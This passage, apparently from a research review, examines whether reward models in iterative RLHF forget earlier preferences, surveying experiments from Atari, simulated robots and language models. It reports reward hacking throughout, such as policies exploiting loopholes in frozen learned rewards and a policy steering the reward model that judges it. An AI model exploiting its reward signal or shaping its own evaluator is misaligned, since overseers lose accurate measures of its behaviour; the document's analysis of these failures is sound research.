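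A reward model that is too simple can cause a cycle even when the policy is never restarted. One example is the straight-line reward model for length, with 500 words as the ideal. Comparisons of short answers give it an upward slope, and the policy moves to 700 words. Comparisons of those longer answers reverse the slope, and the policy may then fall below 500 words, because the line has no peak at which to stop. The cycle occurs only if the policy moves far between retrainings. If developers retrained the reward model after every small move, the slope would flatten near 500 words and the policy would settle there, even though the reward model retained nothing about short answers.

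Cycles caused by overwriting may fade by themselves, because a returning fault brings the comparisons about it back into training. However, Evron and colleagues' guarantee for linear models assumes random order, and these comparisons don't return in random order.

The idea that a network could revive faults forgotten by the model that trains it is older than RLHF for language models. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a refiner network to make computer-generated images of eyes look real. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell refined images from real photographs, and its output was used to train the refiner. They warned that a discriminator updated only on the latest images could forget earlier artifacts, which the refiner might then reintroduce, so they drew half of the refined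 images in each discriminator update from a store of earlier ones. A network trained on the refined images to estimate where an eye is looking had an average error of 7.8 degrees with the store and 12.2 degrees without it. The images made without the store also had obvious artifacts around the corners of the eyes.

This setting resembles a reward model with fixed human preferences, because a refined image counts as fake no matter when the refiner made it. But Shrivastava and colleagues compared only the end results. They didn't test the discriminator on old images or track whether artifacts disappeared and came back, so the store may have helped for other reasons, such as making training more stable. The two networks also have opposing goals, whereas human labellers don't try to defeat the policy.

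### When the policy shapes its own judge

In all these loops, the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next. Standard reinforcement learning ignores this and treats the reward model as fixed during each round. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the consequences by treating the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model follows by retraining fully on the policy's outputs.

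A change to the policy's weights affects its future reward in two ways. It changes which outputs the policy produces, and it changes the reward model that will score them. The full gradient therefore has two parts. The first is the ordinary policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the *parameter-steering* gradient, and they show that including it is equivalent to training the policy on a different reward:

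effective reward = current score + g · I

Here I, the *influence* of an output, is how the reward model's weights would shift if that output counted slightly more in its training data. The vector g is the average direction of weight change that raises the scores of the policy's outputs.

The exact influence is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they replace it with an approximation. If labels give an output's true value directly, the steering term becomes

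−(score − true value) × s

where s measures how easily training changes the output's score. Suppose output P scores 3 but is worth only 1, while output Q scores 2.5 and is worth 2.5. Ordinary training favours P. If s is 4 for P and the correction has a weight of 0.1, P loses 0.8 and drops to 2.2, so training favours Q.

Without this correction, the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining can lower their scores, but by then the policy may have moved on to other overrated outputs. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse* and say that retraining on such outputs can also reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds the steering term to the policy's reward.

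It is less clear that foresight itself improves a policy's alignment. The approximate term always penalises overrated outputs, but the exact one can reward them when correcting one output's score would raise the scores of the policy's other outputs. A policy that maximised its future scores could then gain by producing the overrated output, whether or not the higher scores for the others were accurate. Gauthier and colleagues prove that ordinary training settles on a suboptimal output in a simplified case with a linear reward model, but they don't prove that foresight improves alignment in general.

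#### Experiments with a known true reward

In the main controlled experiment, each output was a point in ten dimensions, and one point had the highest true value, 10. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. It trained for 4,000 iterations on a sliding store of 50 outputs. Each iteration added five new outputs, so an output stayed in the training data for about ten iterations. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away. With the correction, it came close to the best point and stayed there. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results. However, this version of the correction used the true value of each output, which developers would not know.

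Enlarging both of the reward model's layers to 256 units largely prevented the collapse under ordinary training, even with the store of 50 outputs. With the smaller network, stores of between 1 and 500 outputs did not reliably prevent it, but keeping all the outputs allowed the policy to approach the best point. These results fit the idea that forgetting contributed to the collapse. But Gauthier and colleagues did not measure the reward model's accuracy on earlier outputs, and a larger dataset could also have helped it learn regions it had never fitted well.

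#### The Llama experiment

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the policy. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the highest-scoring answer, with or without a correction. The reward model then retrained its final layer on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of Llama. The frozen copy also supplied the preference.

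Gauthier and colleagues tested two forms of the correction. The *relaxed* form used the frozen model's preferences to find overrated answers. The *lookahead* form estimated the errors from the change in scores between the reward model's last two versions, so it needed no extra labels. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the resulting policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

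| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed correction clearly helped, but it had access to the preferences that the reward model was meant to predict. The lookahead correction is closer to something developers could use, but its advantage was small, and all the training runs used a single random seed. The simulated preferences also favoured answers to which the frozen Llama model assigned high probability, and likelihood is a poor substitute for human judgement. The reported comparisons do not include the original policy, so they do not show whether ordinary training made it worse.

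The lookahead correction could make forgetting more harmful. In its simplest form, it adds a bonus when an answer's score has risen since the previous version of the reward model, on the assumption that retraining has corrected an underestimate. If an answer with an old fault scored higher because the reward model had forgotten the earlier preferences against that fault, the correction would reward the fault further.

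#### Why this is not a theory of forgetting

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. The policy's current outputs then fully determine the retrained reward model, so it keeps nothing from earlier training that later training could overwrite. It can still lose accuracy on outputs that are no longer in its data.

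Real neural reward models don't satisfy this assumption. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature at 81 points during training of the small network, and at every point the loss curved downwards in some directions. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the approximation, but it doesn't show that the exact formula predicts how a neural reward model responds to retraining.

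A policy can exploit a reward model's blind spots, which may be regions that the model never learned. Forgetting can also create blind spots where the model was once accurate, and a policy could exploit these in the same way.

### What DAgger guarantees

Keeping all the data, which worked in the controlled experiment, also works in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert. A system that trains only on the expert's own behaviour never learns how to recover from its mistakes. Even if it errs on only 1% of steps in familiar situations, one early mistake can take it into an unfamiliar situation and, in the worst case, lead to errors on most of the remaining steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to solve this problem. In each round, the current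 policy acts, the expert labels the right action for every situation the policy encounters, and a new policy trains on the labels from all rounds so far. In a racing game, the resulting policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while training on more of the expert's own laps brought no improvement.

Their theorem compares the policies from all rounds with the best single policy in hindsight, the one with the lowest average error on all the situations collected. Training on all the data keeps the policies' average error close to that benchmark. At least one policy must be no worse than the average, so some policy in the sequence performs well in the situations its own actions lead to. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the last policy, so performance could still regress in the final round, and developers would need to test earlier policies to find the good one.

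A later version of DAgger is a closer match because it trains a model that, like a reward model, does not choose actions itself. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) learn a model of how a helicopter responds to its controls, then search for the controls that work best according to it. As with a reward model, the search can exploit the model's errors. Their method keeps all the data and takes half of each round's new data from the current controller and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights. They warn that if the exploration data are diluted to a small share of the total, training may fit the model mainly to the learned controllers' data. In their simulations, an earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then plateaued.

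Several of the assumptions behind these guarantees fail for preference learning:

- DAgger's expert gives the right action. A preference label only gives the better of two answers, and both may be bad.
- In the helicopter problem, each observation shows directly what the model should have predicted. A preference label constrains only the gap between two scores, so even a pool of comparisons from every round may not settle how early answers rank against current ones if every pair comes from a single round.
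- The original proof relies on a strongly convex loss or on another training method whose average error provably approaches that of the best single model. Neural reward models have no such guarantee.
- Both results are useful only if some available model has low error on all the collected data. A reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences may not have one.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees apply only to average error. If comparisons involving an old fault make up 2% of the pool, a reward model can misrank every one and still rank 98% of the pool correctly.

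## Control experiments in which a learned reward fails to train a new policy

Video games and simulated robots have a true reward, such as the game's score or the robot's forward speed. Researchers can hide it during training, then use it to measure how well a policy performs. They can also compute the preference labels from it, which keeps the preferences fixed throughout the experiment. Each query shows a pair of short clips, and the reward model scores a clip by adding up the rewards it predicts for each moment.

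These tasks suit the relearning test because researchers can use the true reward to check whether a new policy trained on a frozen reward model has learned the right behaviour. If it hasn't, the reward model may have forgotten how to rank the behaviour of a policy early in training, or it may never have learned to.

### Queries that follow the policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds. When they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, the policies performed poorly. The policy moved on to situations that the early clips did not show, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them,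 and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably showed little scoring. Forgetting did not cause this failure, because the reward model never had labels for the later play.

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels, which might reflect a change in the policy's behaviour, would count for enough once the total was large. Each run used about 5,500 labels, of which 500 compared clips from an untrained policy, so the first 2,500 had dropped out of the training data by the end. Labels arrived fastest early on, and under the paper's labelling schedule the last comparisons of untrained play would have dropped out roughly a third of the way through. The same networks kept training on the newer labels, which could have overwritten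 what they had learned from the dropped ones. Christiano and colleagues did not report how well the final reward model ranked the dropped comparisons, so we don't know whether this happened. The robot experiments used at most 1,400 labels, too few to fill a 3,000-label buffer.

They did suspect that narrow queries caused some harm. In most of the games, labels from people worked about as well as the same number of labels computed from the score, or slightly worse. One possible reason they give for the worse results is that contractors labelled clips at an uneven rate, which could concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the game.

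Later work nevertheless moved the queries even closer to the current policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that many labels are wasted on behaviour the policy no longer produces. The paper compares its method, QPA, with PEBBLE, an established method that queries the clips on which several reward networks disagree most. QPA picks clips at random from the policy's most recent episodes, usually the last ten. It also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones. The table shows average results over five runs, with labels computed from the true reward.

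| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Policy trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged walker, walking (100) | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running (100) | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running (1,000) | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing (10,000) | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door (3,000) | 80% success | 84% success | 100% success |

QPA's advantage over PEBBLE is large for the walker but small for the door, where PEBBLE's success rate had a standard deviation of 40 points. Changing only the queries, without QPA's other two features, also improved results considerably on the three tasks where Hu and colleagues tried it. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the policy's whole history, the policies did worse.

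This is good evidence that narrow queries help the current policy when labels are scarce. It doesn't show what happens to the reward model's accuracy elsewhere. QPA keeps old labels in the training data, so it can dilute early comparisons but not discard them, and Hu and colleagues did not train new policies on the finished reward models. Their theoretical argument has the same limit. They prove that

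average error in the policy's value estimates ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

where ε is the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, γ is the discount applied to future rewards, and α is the error that the value network adds. With their γ of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1. Errors on behaviour that the policy no longer shows do not enter the formula, so they could be of any size.

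On some tasks with the four-legged robot, the policy at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once the labels stopped. This hints that the reward models were accurate mainly around recently queried behaviour. If so, the policy would soon have moved beyond the region where their scores were reliable.

### A better policy and a worse reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a reward model that worked well for one policy can train another. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. The true reward rises with forward speed and falls with the effort of the movements. Each run used 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, or about 40 per round. The labels were simulated and followed the Bradley-Terry model.

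McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between rounds of queries, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps (1 million to 8 million over a whole run), while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. They ran each setting ten times, then froze each final reward model and used it to train five new policies, for a total of 50 per setting.

With more training between queries, the original policies earned more true reward, but the new policies trained on their reward models earned less. Someone who looked only at the original policies would have concluded that longer training was better overall.

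McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to the high-reward region and gave poor guidance to a new policy that started from random behaviour. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the compared clips showed high-reward behaviour, while in a run with 1 million steps the clips covered the whole range of rewards much more evenly. Suppose a reward model correctly scores a speed of 8 above a speed of 7, but gives speeds of 0, 1 and 2 the same score. The original policy, already running at 7, still gets more reward for going faster, but a new policy that is standing still gets no extra reward for starting to move.

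The true reward in this task is simple enough that a linear reward model could in principle have learned it from clips of fast running alone, if speed and effort varied enough between them. McKinney and colleagues used a neural network with two layers of 256 units, which would not necessarily extend the pattern it finds among fast clips to slow ones.

#### Dilution, or never learned?

McKinney and colleagues kept all the comparisons and trained the reward model on them in every round, so it could not have lost early preferences through overwriting or discarding. Dilution is the remaining possibility. But the first round supplies about 40 of the 2,000 comparisons, or 2%, whether the policy trains for 1 million steps or 8 million, so dilution of those comparisons cannot by itself explain why the longer training did more harm.

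Longer rounds do reduce the number of comparisons the reward model gets as the robot progresses from beginner to skilled runner. Suppose the robot needs 400,000 steps to learn to run well. At 20,000 steps per round, this takes 20 rounds, and the reward model gets about 800 comparisons of gradually improving behaviour. At 160,000 steps per round, it takes two and a half rounds, and the reward model gets about 100. With so few comparisons, it may never have learned to rank this behaviour accurately, in which case it had little to forget.

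McKinney and colleagues did not track the reward model's accuracy on early behaviour from round to round, which would be necessary to settle whether it forgot what it had learned or lacked the data to learn it. They could also have run the relearning test on reward models saved partway through. If a new policy could learn to run using the reward model from round 10 but not the one from round 50, the later rounds would have destroyed something useful. If both reward models failed in the same way, the problem would be missing data.

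Some control studies explicitly report forgetting, but in different circumstances. *FLoRA* (2025) addresses it in robots whose reward models adapt to a new style of movement, but the new preferences are introduced deliberately. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to train a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next and does not score behaviour. On the puzzle game Sokoban, this model suffered catastrophic forgetting when queries were chosen uniformly, but not when the method selected them actively. Preference training can therefore cause forgetting in a neural network, though this result is limited evidence about reward models whose queries follow a policy.

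#### Why a small grid gave a different result

The effect did not appear when McKinney and colleagues used a 10 by 10 grid, where the policy starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. More policy training did not noticeably harm the new policies, which often did slightly better than the originals. But beyond 400,000 training steps, the learned rewards moved further from the true reward in EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that can't change the best policy. A reward model can evidently become less accurate and still pass the relearning test.

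McKinney and colleagues think a partial failure is unlikely in the grid. Either the original policy finds the best behaviour under the learned reward in every round, and a new policy then does equally well, or the original policy explores too little and reward learning fails completely.

The way the new policies were obtained may also matter. In the grid experiment, near-optimal policies were calculated directly from the frozen reward, which is possible because the grid is small. These policies never had to improve step by step from random behaviour. If the learned reward failed in HalfCheetah because it guided untrained policies poorly, the grid experiment could not have detected that problem.

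#### Five reward networks instead of one

New policies failed in another way in a larger grid, where a narrow gap joined an inside room to an outside room and the policy earned reward by staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons often included too little of the outside room, even though about a tenth of them came from random behaviour at the start. A single reward network sometimes gave very high scores to outside squares. The original policy did not go to those squares, but a new policy calculated from the whole reward function could head straight for them. Over 20 runs with a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing.

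When McKinney and colleagues averaged the scores of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies' performance hardly changed. The five networks were trained on different random resamples of the comparisons, so they tended to make different errors where data was thin. If their errors were independent, averaging would shrink the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its former size. Smaller errors help because a single square with a falsely high score can be enough to attract a policy.

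The ensemble solved a problem of thin coverage, but McKinney and colleagues did not try it in HalfCheetah. It would help less against forgetting if all five networks had trained on the same narrowed comparisons and lost the same preferences. Wolf and colleagues later used a different method with language models, combining reward models from successive rounds.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the earlier test that inspired this work. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they trained policies for nine games on a mixture of preferences and recordings of expert play. They usually computed the preference labels from the game's score. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they kept every comparison and drew training batches evenly from all of them. The largest experiments used 6,800 labels, of which the 500 initial comparisons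 made up 7%.

The two projects' scores cannot show whether keeping all the preference data made a difference. Without expert recordings, the policies of Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 in Enduro and 3,000 in Beamrider, while those of Christiano and colleagues scored 0 in Enduro and 10,000 in Beamrider. The projects also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which could easily explain gaps in both directions.

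Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new policy on it for 50 million steps. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model should have made the games easier to learn. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

These failures came late in training. In the example runs, the reward model's scores for the new policy kept rising while its true game score collapsed, because the policy had found loopholes in the learned reward. A score has to be fairly high before it can collapse, so the new policies had already got through the early stages of play. If the main problem were that the reward model could no longer rank beginners' behaviour, they should have struggled from the start. (The evidence is weaker if the new policies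 also learned from the expert recordings, since they would then have needed less early guidance from the reward model.)

The reward model's training loss also gives some evidence against forgetting. The loss can't fall below a minimum set by the pairs labelled as ties. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it stayed fairly close to that minimum, so the reward model seems to have fitted most of its stored comparisons, old and new. But points are rare in these two games, and many comparisons were ties between two clips with no scoring. A low average loss could therefore hide mistakes on the few informative comparisons. In Hero, the loss was 50% to 100% above the minimum.

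Ibarz and colleagues explain some of the loopholes differently. The learned rewards matched the true ones well over long stretches of play but less well from moment to moment, and in some games a policy can exploit slightly mistimed rewards. Such an error could have been there from the beginning.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. When they kept collecting labels, loopholes did not last, because those the policy used often appeared in the queries and could be corrected. The true score still sometimes fell temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels. The relearning test collects no new labels, so it can reveal errors that would do only brief harm in a project that keeps collecting comparisons. It is a better guide to what would happen if developers reused an old reward model without new labels.

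### Repaired rewards and longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports better results from a partly learned reward. The method starts with a reward function written by a person and learns a correction from comparisons. In one task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The written reward puts the cost of treatment first, and a policy trained on it saves money but harms the patient's health.

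Two features of the method guard against forgetting. In each round, a new correction network trains on all the comparisons collected so far, so older comparisons can become a smaller share of the data but always remain in it. The written reward also stays fixed, and the method penalizes corrections to runs that this reward already ranks correctly. A bad correction could still outweigh the written reward, but further training can't erase that reward.

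To check whether the repaired rewards had the weakness that McKinney and colleagues found, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to train new policies with different random seeds. In simulations of motorway traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic lockdowns, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance. The researchers then trained these policies for longer than they had trained policies while learning the correction. Performance stayed the same in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

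As in Atari, the insulin failure came after the policy had learned to perform well. Longer training probably led the policy to behaviour that no comparison had covered, so the problem was missing data rather than forgetting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used to repair the reward. Their results may also provide little evidence about beginners' behaviour. In the main experiments on these three tasks, every policy started as a copy of a reference policy that imitated existing strategies or expert demonstrations. If the retrained policies started the same way, they never went through a stage of random behaviour.

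#### A relapse without forgetting

One of their comparison methods shows that a drop in performance can easily be mistaken for forgetting. The method learned the entire reward from preferences, again training fresh networks in every round and keeping all the old comparisons in the training data. The task was to water tomatoes in a small grid, with a reward for the first visit to each tomato. The policy's performance repeatedly fell and recovered as new comparisons came in.

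After about 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had seen many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes. It had learned to reward every entry into a tomato square, which agrees with those pairs. The trained policy stayed around a single tomato, where it could collect that reward indefinitely. The reward model had retained the earlier preferences but generalized wrongly from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that small changes in a learned reward can cause large changes in what the policy does. A fall in performance after retraining is therefore poor evidence of forgetting, even when the reward model is clearly the cause.

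#### Comparing the current policy with a fixed one

Their repair method normally compares a run by the current policy with a run by the reference policy. In a further experiment, they replaced half of these pairs with pairs of runs by the current policy. This made learning less efficient and less stable. Early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, though the pandemic policy eventually did better than with the usual queries. In the insulin task, performance declined in later rounds. The reference policy did not need to be good, since results were largely unchanged when they used one with random weights. Such a policy keeps something like a beginner's behaviour in the queries in every round.

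Differences in the number of labels and the kinds of pairs compared may explain why this result seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that queries about older behaviour waste labels. Some of Hu and colleagues' tasks allowed only 100 labels in total, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected between 361 and 6,241 in every round. With so few labels, it may make sense to use them all on the policy's current behaviour. Picking clips from the policy's whole history also often means comparing one old clip with another, which gives the current policy little guidance. Comparing the current policy with a fixed one shows whether the current behaviour is any better, and it also puts the scores of new and old behaviour on the same scale.

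## Language-model experiments over several rounds of feedback

A language model has usually learned from example answers before RLHF, so it doesn't start with random behaviour. Its reward model also starts from a pretrained network, which could help it rank answers for which it no longer has labels. Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on language models over several rounds of feedback. They varied which comparisons trained the reward model, how reward models from different rounds were combined, and where the policy started each round.

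### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each arrangement ran for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds. Each round used 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of policy training.

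Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues used the gold reward model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They plot these gold scores against the policy's KL divergence, in nats, from the original fine-tuned checkpoint. They publish curves but few exact scores, so it is easier to tell which methods did better than how much better they did.

In the first round, the policy *over-optimised* the reward model, meaning its learned score kept rising while its gold score fell. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score dropped below zero. For a 256-token answer, the longest allowed, 200 nats corresponds to a typical token being slightly more than twice as likely as under the original checkpoint.

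Later rounds went better when the policy restarted from the original checkpoint each time. The learned scores followed the gold scores more closely, and the policy could move further before its answers got worse. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round.

### Which comparisons to keep

The three rules for choosing training data differ in both the number and the age of the comparisons they use. The table covers the fourth round, with restarted policies.

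| Rule | Comparisons in training | Of which from round 1 | Gold scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 0 | Much better than in round 1 |
| Even sample from all rounds | 1,000 | About 250 | Slightly better than latest only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | 1,000 | Best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |

Pooling was already ahead in the second round, but this lead is hard to attribute to the old comparisons because the pooled reward model also had more data. In round 4, it trained on four times as many comparisons and, with five passes in batches of 32, received about 625 weight updates instead of 156. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger training sets reduce over-optimisation. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed another reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy alone.

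The sample and the latest-only set were the same size, so they give a fairer test of how much old comparisons help. The sample did only slightly better, and the latest-only rule was run with four seeds instead of eight, so the difference could be noise. Making the sample cover every instruction exactly once helped only a little.

The latest-only experiment is also close to a relearning test. In round 4, the reward model was trained only on answers from the round 3 policy, but it then scored a policy restarted from the original checkpoint. The round 4 policies still did better than the round 1 policies, even though the round 1 reward model was trained only on the original checkpoint's answers and the round 4 reward model had no labels for them. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, new policies could not learn to run from reward models trained mostly on skilled running. One likely reason is that the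 restarted language model could already write reasonable answers, so it needed less guidance than a robot that starts with random movements.

The fourth round scored better on average than the earlier ones, so the averages don't suggest that faults returned every second round, as they could in theory. But the average gold score could still rise if one fault, such as invented references, came back in 5% of answers while the other answers improved.

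Wolf and colleagues also consider whether the loop could settle on a reward model that further retraining would not change. A known theorem guarantees this under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet that condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

#### The missing accuracy table

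These results don't show whether the reward models forgot anything, because Wolf and colleagues don't report accuracy on earlier rounds' comparisons. The reward model trained only on the latest data may have misranked many round 1 pairs without harming the policy, or it may have ranked them correctly because what it learned from later answers also applied to earlier ones. Measuring each reward model's accuracy on every round's comparisons would settle this, and the gold reward model could easily supply the labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot, gives such accuracies for reward models trained on all the data collected so far. On one type of comparison, accuracy on the oldest batch rose from 72.5% to 74.2% over three retrainings.

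Wolf and colleagues report the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which can't replace such a table. They rescale the learned and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then measure how much the two distributions differ. If three answers have gold scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the reward model gives them 3, 2 and 1, the two distributions are identical, although the model ranks every pair the wrong way round. The discrepancy was consistently low in the final round under the latest-only rule, but this doesn't rule out forgetting. They also calculated it on answers from the policy in training, not on stored pairs from earlier rounds.

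Every reward model in these experiments started from the same checkpoint. The results therefore bear on discarding and dilution, but they can't show overwriting.

### Using the old reward models as a memory

A team that has discarded its old comparisons may still have the reward models trained on them. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of reusing these models. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score (*worst-case optimisation*), or averaged the models' weights to make a single network.

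Suppose the round 1 reward model scores an honest answer 1 and an answer with an invented reference 0, while the round 4 reward model scores them 0.8 and 1. The average scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so the honest answer wins. It wins by more if we take the lowest scores, which are 0.8 and 0. However, taking the lowest score works only if the reward models use a common scale. Subtracting 3 from all the round 4 scores changes none of that reward model's predictions, but the lowest scores become −2.2 and −2, so the answer with the invented reference wins. The gap between the averages stays at 0.4.

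With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights gave no significant advantage over using the latest reward model alone. The two kinds of averaging performed similarly, except at intermediate KL divergences. Weight averaging takes less compute because the policy trains against one network, while averaging scores in round 4 requires running four.

The 160-million-parameter reward models did better under every method, with the largest gains under score averaging and worst-case optimisation. By the fourth round, these two methods approached the results of pooling. Old reward models can therefore partly make up for missing comparisons, at least when they are large enough.

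It is less clear whether combining reward models from different rounds helps because the older ones retain earlier preferences. Averaging also cancels some of the random errors of individual networks, as it did in the grid experiment of McKinney and colleagues, where all five networks had trained on data from every round. A useful control would combine four reward models that have all trained on the latest comparisons and differ only in their random seeds. If that combination did just as well, the preferences retained by older reward models would not explain the benefit.

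### Where the policy starts

The policy could restart from the original checkpoint, continue from the end of the previous round, or start somewhere in between. For the last option, Wolf and colleagues averaged two sets of weights:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous end

If η is 0, every round starts from the original checkpoint. If it is 1, each round continues from the last policy.

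Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that started between the restart point and the previous round's policy improved on average from round to round, but individual runs that had badly over-optimised early never recovered.

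The failure of the continued policies seems to come mainly from the policy itself and its falling entropy, not from how the reward models' training data was sampled. The continued policies and one group of restarted policies both used reward models trained on comparisons sampled evenly from all rounds, yet the restarted group improved with every round.

These runs also show that self-correction works only if the policy still writes some better answers for people to choose. If 99% of its answers share a fault, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs compare a faulty answer with a sound one. The next reward model then learns little about the fault, and a low-entropy policy rarely produces the sound answers that should be rewarded.

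Starting in between also worked much better with a larger reward model (160 million parameters), and Wolf and colleagues suggest that after more rounds it might match or beat restarting. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each round normally uses the last policy as its reference, and errors from noisy labels can build up. Merging several earlier policies to form the reference made training more stable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits such as misanthropy did not grow stronger when every cycle of DPO restarted from the initial model.

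### Reward models that carry over between rounds

In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept training the same reward model from round to round, so new comparisons could overwrite what it had learned from old ones. In their main experiments, two small language models worked together to summarise Reddit posts, write code, call software tools or plan trips. The labels came from a formula for the true reward. Each round produced 20 comparisons, and only the four with the best winning answers went into training.

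A discount factor, λ, set how often training drew on older rounds. A λ of 0 uses only the latest comparisons, and a λ of 1 treats all rounds alike. With a λ of 0.8, about 17% of the training data in the fourth round comes from the first round and 34% from the fourth. With a λ of 0.2, less than 1% comes from the first round and 80% from the fourth.

The best λ for training a reward model was above 0.5 on all four tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained the policies directly on the comparisons with a form of DPO, the best λ was between 0 and 0.2 on most tasks. The table shows how well the policies trained against a reward model did, averaged over five runs.

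| Task and measure | Comparisons collected before training | All rounds, no discount | All rounds, λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, quality score | 70.9% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
| Code, tests passed | 46.4% | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| Tool use, correct calls | 7.5% | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| Travel plans, valid plans | 63.6% | 69.8% | 70.5% |

The first two columns use the same total number of comparisons, so the improvement comes from collecting them as the policies changed. Giving older rounds somewhat less weight improved results further, especially on summaries and tool use. But old comparisons were a poor substitute for new ones. When Liu and colleagues trained only on comparisons from several rounds earlier, results on code and tool use got worse as the data got older.

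The reward model may have needed its old comparisons because new training overwrote what it had learned from them, or because it had too little data without them. With a λ of 0, it had four different comparisons to learn from in each round, compared with up to 16 when it drew on all four rounds. Liu and colleagues favour an explanation like the second, arguing that a reward model needs varied examples to score answers well, while direct training benefits more from a few excellent ones. To find out whether the old preferences had been overwritten, they would have had to test the reward model on the early pairs.

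#### Updating after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated one reward model after every 64 comparisons, without training on earlier batches again. They also updated the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, after every batch. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Their best version, which also looked for pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a single round of RLHF with 200,000. If later updates overwrote what the reward model had learned earlier, the policy still improved a lot.

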